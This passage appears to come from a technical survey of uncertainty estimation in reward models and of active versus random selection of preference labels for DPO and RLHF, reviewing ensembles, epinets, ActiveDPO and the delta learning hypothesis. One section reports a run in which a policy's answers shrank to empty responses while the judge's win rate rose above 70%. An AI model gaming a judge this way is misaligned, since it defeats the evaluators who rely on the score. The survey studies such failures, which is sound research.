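In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction with a picture that might be a rabbit or a duck. They ask how one person's answer should change the prediction for the next person. In the top row of the table, the prediction stays the same after one vote, while in the bottom row, one vote for the first response raises it from 50% to 90.5%. An ordinary network outputs a single probability for each pair, so its output is the same in both rows.

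Under the Bradley-Terry model, each reward is a fixed number, and the only randomness is in which response the annotator picks. Some reward models, such as the *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), also predict a spread for each reward. If that spread represents noise in annotators' judgements, choosing comparisons whose rewards have a wide spread has the same fault as choosing those with predictions near 50%.

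### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task with some random variation. The members should agree where the labels determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble by copying a pre-trained language model several times, giving each copy a new, randomly initialized output layer, and fine-tuning every copy in full. They randomly weighted each comparison 0 or 2 for each member, so every member learned from a different half of the data.

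The variance of the members' predicted probabilities then estimates the epistemic term. If three members all predict 50%, the variance is zero, whereas predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% have the same average but a high variance. The variance of the rewards themselves can be misleading, because only differences between rewards matter. If one member scores two responses 3 and 2 and another scores them 13 and 12, both give a gap of 1, even though their scores for each response differ by 10. *RewardUQ* measures the spread of rewards, so it penalises members whose rewards drift away from zero.

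Ten full copies of a reward model take ten times the memory and computation of one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two designs that need less of both, in which the members share one transformer and differ only in their output layers or in low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds a learned correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters alone performed poorly because the transformer had never learned to predict rewards, so the team first fine-tuned it on part of the preference data. A developer who wants to use the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label would have to collect that part without it.

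Sharing a transformer also makes the members more alike. Linear output layers trained to convergence on the same features and labels, with the usual penalty on large weights, all reach the same solution, so they stop disagreeing even when there are few labels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) instead penalize each small network, or head, for moving away from its own random starting weights. Where the data don't determine a weight, each head keeps roughly its starting value, so the heads still disagree there.

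### Epistemic neural networks

Osband and colleagues generalise the ensemble to a network with a second input $z$, the epistemic index. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible set of predictions, and the variation across values represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble, $z$ is simply the number of the member. Their own cheaper design, the epinet, adds two small networks to an existing one:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x),z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x),z)$$

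Here $\mu$ is the existing network and $\phi(x)$ are features from inside it. The learnable part $\sigma^L$ starts with outputs close to zero. The prior network $\sigma^P$ has random weights that never change. Training the small networks does not alter the features.

Suppose $\mu$ predicts a gap of 0 for some pair, and the prior network adds 2 for one value of $z$ and −1.5 for another. If plenty of labels show that the gap is 1, the learnable part learns to add −1 and 2.5 respectively, so both totals equal 1. On a pair unlike any labelled one, the learnable part has not been trained to cancel the prior network, so the totals still differ. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), which applies the method to recommending new content, notes that prior networks improve most on plain ensembles when data are scarce, and data are always scarce when label collection begins.

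The Google DeepMind system for online training uses an ensemble of this kind. Asghari and colleagues put 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trained ones on top of a 9-billion-parameter model, adding under 5% to its parameters. They freeze the large model and update only the trained heads. The variance was informative even before the first label. In one example, the policy gave sixteen answers when asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." Since the heads were still random, the difference must have come from the pre-trained model's features.

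The original evidence for epinets comes from image recognition. Osband and colleagues scored models on the probability they assigned to the labels of several images together. Models score better on this test if they can distinguish ambiguous images from ones they haven't learned to classify. On this measure, a frozen image classifier with an epinet beat an ensemble of 100 separately trained classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet barely changed accuracy on single images. But people almost always agree on what such images show, so the test involved little of the annotator noise that makes preferences difficult to learn.

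### Treating the network as linear

A different approach keeps a single reward model and estimates how far its weights could move and still fit the labels. The simplest version considers only the last layer. With features $\phi$ and a linear output, a Laplace approximation replaces the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred on the best fit. The Gaussian's inverse covariance is $H = M + \lambda I$, where $M$ is the information matrix of experimental design and $\lambda$ comes from the prior on the weights. The standard error of a predicted gap is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. *RewardUQ* follows Das and colleagues in dropping the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ from the sum that defines $M$. These factors change with the weights, so keeping them would require recomputing the whole sum after every update.

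To include the deeper layers, one can treat the network as linear for small changes $\delta$ in its weights:

$$r_{\theta+\delta}(x,y) \approx r_\theta(x,y) + \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)^\top \delta$$

The gradient now replaces the features in the formula. If only the last layer is trainable, the gradient is that layer's input, and the formula reduces to the last-layer method. If deeper layers are trainable too, two responses with identical last-layer features can have different gradients. Gradients might therefore distinguish a sound proof from a subtly flawed one that has the same features in a frozen model. The drawback is that a gradient is large, with one entry for each trainable weight.

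### ActiveDPO

*ActiveDPO*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies the gradient version to DPO. It uses the policy's implicit reward, so the uncertainty it measures belongs to the model in training. For a prompt and two responses, let $g = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$. The selection rule picks the pair with the highest

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{selected}} g g^\top$$

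If $V$ starts as the identity matrix and every gradient $g$ has length 1, a pair whose gradient is at right angles to all earlier ones scores 1. A pair that repeats one earlier pick scores 0.71, and one that repeats four identical earlier picks scores 0.45. The score therefore favours pairs that would move the weights in new directions.

Each round in the experiments ran as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and generate three responses to each with the current policy, which gives 3,000 candidate pairs.
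2. Compute each response's gradient for adapters of rank 128 only, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products between gradients.
3. Scale the gradients to length 1.
4. Select 50 pairs one at a time, adding each to $V$ before choosing the next, so that the batch does not fill up with near-duplicates.
5. Label the 50 pairs, train with DPO for four epochs, and start again.

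Performance stopped improving beyond 8,192 dimensions. Scaling the gradients helped on long answers but made little difference on summaries. *ActiveDPO* gives two incompatible reasons for the scaling. It states in one passage that longer texts have smaller gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour short answers, and in another that longer responses have larger gradients, so the same rule would favour long ones.

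The tests used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarize Reddit posts and write long answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset. Policies trained on pairs chosen by ActiveDPO generally received a higher average reward than those trained on pairs chosen at random, by APO, or by APLP, an earlier heuristic that uses differences in estimated reward. APLP did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. By win rate against the starting model, ActiveDPO generally led only in the last few rounds.

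These results are encouraging, but an existing reward model both supplied the labels and graded the trained policies, and it graded them on only 100 prompts per task. ActiveDPO also got fresh responses from the policy as it improved, while the APO baseline did not, so part of the advantage over APO may come from newer responses instead of better selection. Random selection is a more informative baseline, but *ActiveDPO* does not report how many labels the method saves compared with it.

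Another limitation is that the theory covers only very wide, fully connected networks. For these, the error in an estimated gap is provably at most a multiple of the score plus a small constant. Part of the argument has no general proof for transformers.

A separate experiment supports selecting data according to the policy being trained. The team fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two disjoint sets of example answers, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest, whereas a selection rule that ignores the policy would choose the same data for both.

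### Memory and computation

| Estimator | Extra storage | Work per response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of $K$ models | $K-1$ more models | $K$ passes through a large model |
| Ensemble of $K$ adapters | $K$ adapters and output layers | $K$ passes |
| Heads on a shared model, with or without prior networks | Small heads; under 5% more parameters for the 200 networks of Asghari and colleagues | One pass, plus the heads |
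| Bayesian last layer | One matrix; 67 megabytes for 4,096 features | One pass |
| *ActiveDPO* | Compressed gradients and one matrix; about 370 megabytes for 3,000 responses | One forward and one backward pass |

ActiveDPO would be impractical without the random projection. Adapter gradients are 1–2% of the size of the model, so for 7 billion parameters and 3,000 responses they would fill roughly 0.8 to 1.7 terabytes at four bytes per number, and $V$ would have at least 5 quadrillion entries. Even with the projection, each round computes 3,000 gradients to choose 50 pairs, or 60 gradients per label. That much computation is reasonable if people provide the labels at a dollar each, but it may not be if a model provides them for a fraction of a cent.

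### Whether the estimates predict errors

Gleave and Irving used a reward model of 417 million parameters to select 4,096 pairs of summaries from a dataset of human comparisons, picking each pair from 16 random candidates. They tried the pair with the prediction nearest 50%, the pair with the greatest ensemble variance, and a rule that followed one randomly chosen ensemble member. Over five runs, none of these methods did significantly better than random selection.

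Yet the model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when it predicted 70%, annotators agreed about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. The model agreed with annotators on 62% of test pairs, so it would also have been calibrated if it had assigned 62% to its preferred response in every pair, even though those probabilities would not have shown where it was likely to be wrong.

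To test the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the data and used it to generate the labels, so that the true probability for every pair was known. They then ranked the pairs by ensemble variance and by actual error. The correlation between the rankings was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. If so, there is a trade-off, because staying close to that model also lets fine-tuning succeed with few labels. Their models were small and the task narrow, so the result is evidence against ensembles of this type more than against later methods.

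*RewardUQ*, a broader and more recent comparison, covers 20 heads on a frozen model, eight low-rank adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout. The dropout method switches off random parts of a DPO-trained policy's final features 20 times and measures how much the implicit reward changes. The team trained the methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. They ran the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

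Predicted probabilities were typically within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies, and the frequencies rarely fell far outside the predicted bounds. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the team had chosen its settings partly for good calibration and because bounds of 0% and 100% would contain any frequency. The main ranking therefore also rewards a method for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong. A method counts as confident when the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

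The Bayesian last layer, one of the least compute-intensive methods, performed best in most settings, but the 20 heads did better on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the model frozen did much better when it was already a trained reward model, and did worse than adapters and dropout when it was a general language model. Those reward models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from one makes sense if it suits the task, but a developer who has few labels because the task is new may not have that option.

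RewardBench records only which response is better, so *RewardUQ* could not repeat Gleave and Irving's comparison with known probabilities. *RewardUQ* also did not use any of the estimates to choose what to label, so a high ranking is no evidence that a method would save labels.

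## Choosing comparisons by uncertainty, and the case for choosing at random

A developer who can afford only some of the available labels can draw pairs at random, or score the candidates and send the highest-scoring ones to the annotator. The case for scoring them, known as active selection, rests on five claims:

1. Labels are the main cost of preference fine-tuning.
2. Some pairs teach the learner more than others.
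3. The learner can recognise those pairs before anyone labels them.
4. Recognising them costs less than the labels it saves.
5. A learner that knows the rewards better produces a better policy.

The claim that labels are expensive holds for human annotators but is doubtful when a model does the labelling for a hundredth of the price. The Fisher information implies that pairs differ in value. Whether better knowledge of rewards improves the policy has to be tested with experiments on pairs with a large quality gap. The remaining questions are whether the learner can recognise useful pairs and how much computation this takes. Random selection is hard to beat because it needs no extra computation and preserves the variety of the pool.

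### Four rules and three pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed two simple scores for DPO. One is the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, which they estimate from $N$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

The score is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. It applies to the prompt, so it cannot distinguish two pairs of responses to the same prompt. It also tends to favour prompts with long answers, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

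Their other score, certainty, is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, $|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)|$. They first label the pairs with the largest difference, which the policy ranks most confidently, because DPO makes its largest corrections when a confident ranking turns out to be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement, the variance of several reward models' predictions. The Sharpe-ratio method of Belakaria and colleagues starts instead from how much a label would change the policy. Let $p$ be the policy's predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response. If the annotator does prefer it, the gradient of the DPO loss has length $(1-p)g$, and otherwise $pg$, where $g$ depends on the two responses. Choosing pairs by the average length alone would favour a pair of one sensible answer and one piece of gibberish, because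 the gradient would be very large in the unlikely case that the annotator preferred the gibberish. Belakaria and colleagues therefore divide the average by the standard deviation, as investors do when they compare returns with risk. With both outcomes equally likely, this gives

$$\frac{g/2}{|2p-1|\,g/2} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}$$

Because the gradient's size cancels, the score takes little compute but no longer measures how much the policy would change. It ranks pairs only by how close the prediction is to 50%, which is the exact reverse of the certainty rule.

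A weighted version replaces the equal odds with the policy's own prediction and gives $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,/\,|2p-1|$. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well and suggested that the prior might not be needed. A simpler explanation is that both scores fall steadily as $p$ moves away from 50%, so they put any set of pairs in the same order.

Three invented pairs show how far the rules can diverge:

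| Pair | Prompt entropy | Difference in implicit reward | Predictions of three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-line poems about autumn | 60 | 0.1 | 50%, 52%, 54% |
| "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia | 3 | 2 | 85%, 88%, 91% |
| Two long answers about refinancing a mortgage | 90 | 0.5 | 20%, 65%, 95% |

| Rule | Labelled first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Mortgage (90) | Poems (60) | Capital (3) |
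| Certainty | Capital (2) | Mortgage (0.5) | Poems (0.1) |
| Disagreement | Mortgage (0.095) | Capital (0.0006) | Poems (0.0003) |
| Sharpe ratio | Poems (20) | Mortgage (4.1) | Capital (1.3) |

The four rules produce four different orders. The Sharpe ratio selects the poems, and if they really are equally good, the label will reflect only annotator noise. The certainty rule selects a question that the policy has probably got right. Entropy and disagreement both select the mortgage question, but entropy does so only because the answers are long.

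The argument for the certainty rule depends on how often the policy is wrong. DPO multiplies each update by a weight, which is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal. At a difference of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the policy has ranked the pair wrongly and 0.12 if it has ranked it correctly. If the policy gets a share $q$ of such pairs wrong, their average weight is about $0.12 + 0.76q$, so the rule raises the average weight above 0.5 only when $q$ is above one half. The rule could still help for another reason, for example if the responses in those pairs differ more and $g$ is larger.

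### Evidence that selection helps

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which three reward networks disagreed most. To test this rule, they compared it with choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels and five runs per robotics task, and 5,500 labels and three runs per Atari game. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. The team called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each label directly.

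Later work on control tasks is similarly mixed. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing comparisons by disagreement helped a simulated robot learn to open a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that this method beat random selection when the learner began with 25, 50 or 100 labels, with the largest gain at 50. Its explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large brought a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour shown in each clip mattered much more.

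Most of these studies simulate the annotator. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also used labels from crowd workers, and no method did better on those labels by choosing comparisons actively than by choosing them at random. None of the methods learned the workers' preferences well, so the test provides little evidence about selection with a good reward model. But it shows that a method that succeeds with a perfectly consistent simulator may not succeed with a group of people.

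The early evidence from language models was more encouraging. Muldrew and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model to continue film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In each round they generated two responses to each of several thousand prompts, selected 128 pairs, had GPT-4 label them, and retrained the model from its starting weights on all the labels so far. GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. The win rates below, averaged over nine runs, compare the trained model with the starting model for reviews and with human summaries for Reddit posts.

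| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Entropy, then certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

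The standard errors are mostly about one percentage point. Entropy alone barely differs from random selection. Certainty does better, except in the first round, when every implicit reward is still zero. On reviews, certainty reached 82% with 256 labels. Random selection would need about 450 by interpolation, so certainty took over 40% fewer labels, but its lead shrinks from six points at 256 labels to two at 768.

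Muldrew and colleagues also compared the policy's predictions with GPT-4's labels and found that the certainty rule selected many pairs that the policy had ranked confidently but wrongly. This fits their explanation, although selecting for confidence will also yield more pairs that the policy has ranked confidently and correctly.

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, report matching DPO with about half the labels. Their theory treats preference learning as a dueling bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins, but the guarantee does not cover the practical method, ADPO. ADPO buys a label only when the two implicit rewards differ by less than a threshold. For the remaining pairs, it assumes that the policy's own ranking is correct and trains on that. (The printed formula has the two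 cases the other way round, but the surrounding text and the label counts only make sense this way.)

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a stored dataset of 62,000 pairs and averaged its scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
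| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the policy's own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

After 35,700 labels, DPO without selection was already within 0.06 points of its final score, so matching that score with about half the labels is not a demanding test. Without the policy's own labels, ADPO scored slightly below that early checkpoint despite using more queried labels, so the gain seems to come from the policy's own labels. The gain also depends on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five, ADPO averaged about 0.3 points less than full DPO. Ji and colleagues also compared four thresholds on these benchmarks, and their main results use the one that scored highest.

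Belakaria and colleagues tested the Sharpe ratio on GPT-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, using existing response pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit. Before each update, they scored 384 pairs and revealed the labels of the 64 with the highest scores, up to a total of 28,672 labels. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the datasets' preferred responses, seeing each pair in both orders. Selecting pairs this way gave win rates up to 5% higher than ordinary DPO with the same number of labels. Since the score depends only on how close the predicted preference probability is to 50%, this is evidence for labelling the pairs that Muldrew and colleagues would label last.

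Selection also has some support on problems with correct answers. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with several simpler selection rules. After four rounds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, random selection raised one model's accuracy from 23.5% to 34.6%. Selecting by entropy raised it to 36.6%, a certainty rule to 37.3% and the two combined to 39.4%. The certainty rule takes the least certain pairs first, again the reverse of the original. On harder competition problems, random selection was slightly ahead of all three after the first round.

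*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) covers a related task, training a model to judge individual steps of a solution. Training on 256,000 selected examples gave consistently better results than training on 256,000 drawn at random from the full pool of over a million. Each step is either correct or incorrect, so uncertainty about its label is mostly epistemic.

### The test by Oh and colleagues

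*Random Is Hard to Beat* is the most direct challenge. In it, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the combined rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which takes the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

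Both arms used the same prompts, starting model, number of labels and number of updates. Each run made 625 updates in batches of 64 and used every sample four times, so it needed about 10,000 labelled pairs. The labels came from one of several judges: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver), or a version of GPT-5. The same judge then compared the trained model with the starting model. Oh and colleagues ran each setting three times and measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

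| Judge | Settings | Random selection had the higher average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 |

Random selection did better than active selection in 17 of 27 settings. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit. Active selection looks worse than that with the GPT-5 judges, where random selection led by 3 to 19 percentage points, usually more than the spread between runs. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 49.0% of comparisons with its starting point after training on selected pairs, and 54.7% after training on random pairs.

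Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Responses from the current policy may already be so informative that a random pair is nearly as good as a selected one. And models with strong pretraining may need only an adjustment of style, which they can learn well enough from a broad sample. Both are plausible, but the experiments do not isolate either, because they include no weakly pretrained models and no stored responses.

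Selection did seem to prevent some failed runs. On the harmlessness task with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and nothing with selected ones. With DeBERTa, the losses were 12.4 and 0.4 points. The random runs also varied greatly. With Beaver, the average and spread are roughly what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. Oh and colleagues describe a collapsed run in which Gemma-2B's answers grew shorter until all sixteen sampled responses were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%.

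They present this protection as a benefit for fragile models, with Gemma-2B as the clearest case, but their full results are mixed. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed with random pairs on harmlessness but with selected pairs on UltraFeedback. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 settings with random selection and in three with active selection. If each of these drops reflects one bad run out of three, random selection had six collapses in 81 runs and active selection had three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

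### What selection costs

Oh and colleagues found that selecting, labelling and training on a batch took 180.9 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds for random pairs. The extra time goes into generating more candidates and scoring them.

The absolute cost of selection is small compared with the cost of human labels. If each cycle covers a batch of 64 pairs, 10,000 labels take about 156 cycles, and selection adds roughly seven and a half hours on one GPU. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, that comes to $30, the price of about 23 human labels at $1.30 each. Selection would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the 10,000 labels by 0.2%. If a model provided the labels at one cent each, $30 would buy 3,000 of them, so selection would have to save 30%.

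Other versions require more computation. On the film-review task, the certainty rule of Muldrew and colleagues requires generating about 62 responses per label, compared with two for random selection. Adding the entropy step requires drawing eight responses to each of 32,000 prompts before choosing 128 pairs, which adds about 2,000 responses per label. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using certainty alone, partly because estimating entropy adds complexity for an inconsistent gain. The Sharpe ratio requires less computation because it uses only the probabilities of responses that already exist.

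So with human annotators, the expense of choosing comparisons is rarely the obstacle. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, choosing cost more than it saved mainly because their rule did not reduce the number of labels needed.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Labels | Policy size (parameters) | Responses | Labels bought first for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | 128–768 | about 0.8 billion | New each round | Largest difference in implicit reward | Win rate 1–6 points higher on average |
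| Ji and colleagues | 32,000 | 7 billion | Stored | Small differences | No gain without the policy's own labels |
| Belakaria and colleagues | up to 28,672 | up to 8 billion | Stored | Smallest difference | Win rate up to 5% higher |
| Oh and colleagues | about 10,000 | 1.7–7 billion | New each batch | High entropy, then largest difference | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 settings |

Muldrew et al. and Oh et al. used nearly the same rule, so something else must explain why their results differ, and the label budget is a strong candidate. Muldrew et al.'s largest budget was 768 labels, and by then the advantage on film reviews had narrowed.

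With a larger budget, the certainty rule could also become a disadvantage. Early in training, the implicit reward is often wrong, even on pairs it ranks with high certainty. If the policy later ranks 80% of the selected pairs correctly, the average DPO weight at a difference of 2 falls to 0.27, about half the weight of a close pair. The rule would then use labels on pairs that barely change the policy. This could explain why several of the actively trained models in Oh and colleagues' experiments stayed close to their starting points, with win rates near 50% and little change in benchmark accuracy. They did not report how often the selected pairs were ranked correctly, so this explanation is untested.

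Stronger pretraining may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gains on GSM8K came from a recent model. Retraining from scratch after every batch is also an unlikely cause. In a smaller experiment with three runs, Muldrew and colleagues made a single update per batch without resetting the model, and selecting comparisons by certainty still beat selecting them at random on film reviews.

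Label noise is another possible explanation, since noisier labels would make confident mistakes harder to identify. Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 as annotator because it gave the same answer twice on more than 90% of 50 test pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Positive sentiment is also a simple criterion. But Oh and colleagues also found no consistent gain when the labels came from reward models that always prefer the response they score higher, which removes this noise.

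Their negative result is also limited in scope, because they tested only one selection rule, on two preference datasets, with no model above 7 billion parameters. They did not try rules that favour variety or use epistemic uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues select pairs by the variance of an epistemic neural network and report a roughly tenfold reduction in labels, though their comparison changes more than the selection rule. Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal selection improved reward models, which is a different outcome from improving a policy.

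### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The uncertainty-based and random arms need the same starting model, candidate responses, number of labels and training settings. Otherwise, the effects of newer responses or extra training could be mistaken for better selection, a problem that also affects ActiveDPO's comparison with APO. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a protocol with a random arm of equal size drawn from the same pool, plus controls that match the selected data on response length and initial reward. These controls would show whether disagreement itself helps or whether the rule only finds long answers and hard prompts. The paper's pilot includes the random arm but not the matched controls.

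The comparison should also cover several label budgets and report how many labels each method needs to reach the same quality. An advantage at 256 labels may disappear by 10,000, and a win rate at one budget doesn't show how much money a developer would save. The random arm should get extra labels equal in cost to the computation used for selection. If one arm uses labels that the policy generates, as in ADPO, the other should too.

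Finally, studies should grade results with a different judge from the one that supplied the labels, and should also check benchmark accuracy, because a judge that rewards empty answers will score a collapsed model highly. Repeating runs is as important, because one collapse in three runs can move the average by ten points. None of the four studies in the table compares the largest-difference and smallest-difference rules under the same conditions. That experiment would require little more than reversing the sort order, and it would show whether the implicit reward identifies useful pairs.

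## Pairs with a large quality gap

A label on a close pair gives a reward model the most information about the size of the gap, but training a policy on that pair may hardly improve the policy. A policy improves when training moves probability from worse responses to better ones, and this shift helps more when the two responses differ a lot in quality.

### A close pair and a wide pair

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a question about vaccines, each equally often. Answers A and B are clear and accurate, with rewards of 4 and 3.9. Answer C is muddled and has a reward of 1. The developer can buy one label comparing A with either B or C.

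For a reward model, the close pair is the better purchase, because its label carries over five times as much information about the gap.

For a policy trained with DPO, let $\Delta$ be the true quality gap and $d$ the difference in implicit reward, both measured as the better response minus the worse one. If the annotator picks the better response, the update raises $d$ with weight $1-\sigma(d)$. If the annotator picks the worse one, the update lowers $d$ with weight $\sigma(d)$. The better response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the average push towards it is

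$$\sigma(\Delta)\,[1-\sigma(d)] - [1-\sigma(\Delta)]\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(d)$$

| Pair | Gap | Information per label | Average push at $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.045 | 0.453 |

The push is 18 times as strong on the wide pair. Moving probability from C to A also gains 3 points of reward, 30 times the 0.1 gained by moving the same amount from B to A. If the gradients are otherwise similar, the first update on the wide pair raises the policy's expected reward about 540 times as much as the first update on A and B.

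The advantage has limits. The push disappears once $d$ reaches $\Delta$, so the policy learns little more from a wide pair that it already ranks correctly and confidently. Moving probability away from C helps directly only if the policy sometimes writes answers like C. In many experiments, a much weaker model wrote the rejected response, which the policy would almost never produce. Such pairs can help only if the policy generalises from the contrast.

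### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training on some natural pairs can make a model better than the chosen responses, even though those responses are no better than what the model already writes, so imitating them would not help. "Delta" is their word for the quality gap.

Their simplest test counts bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and the data set no upper limit. Reversing the preference reduced the original average to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost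 unchanged.

Effects on general quality are smaller. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 62.7 when the model was fine-tuned only on its own answers, and to 63.2 when it was trained to prefer the smaller model's answers.

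Geng and colleagues ran their most practical test on Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the version before preference training. Tülu 3's developers had built their preference data from the responses of much larger models, with about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without buying any labels. Training on these pairs raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o judged the larger model's response to be better in 80.5% of pairs.

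To see how large the gap has to be, Geng and colleagues trained on response pairs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o scoring the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than before training. Both responses in these pairs were strong and close in quality, and the probability of both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

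They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. The student and two teachers are each represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers to the weaker one's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference always has a positive component along the true direction. The rest is error, but in a high-dimensional space it is almost unrelated to the student's own error, so a short enough training run improves the student's accuracy overall.

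The gain can be tiny if the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to each other. For example, a student that is right 74.7% of the time, with teachers that are right 66.7% and 59.7% of the time, would then reach 74.9% at most. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels and the student can reach about 88%. Two models from one family probably share many mistakes, which may be part of why pairing them works.

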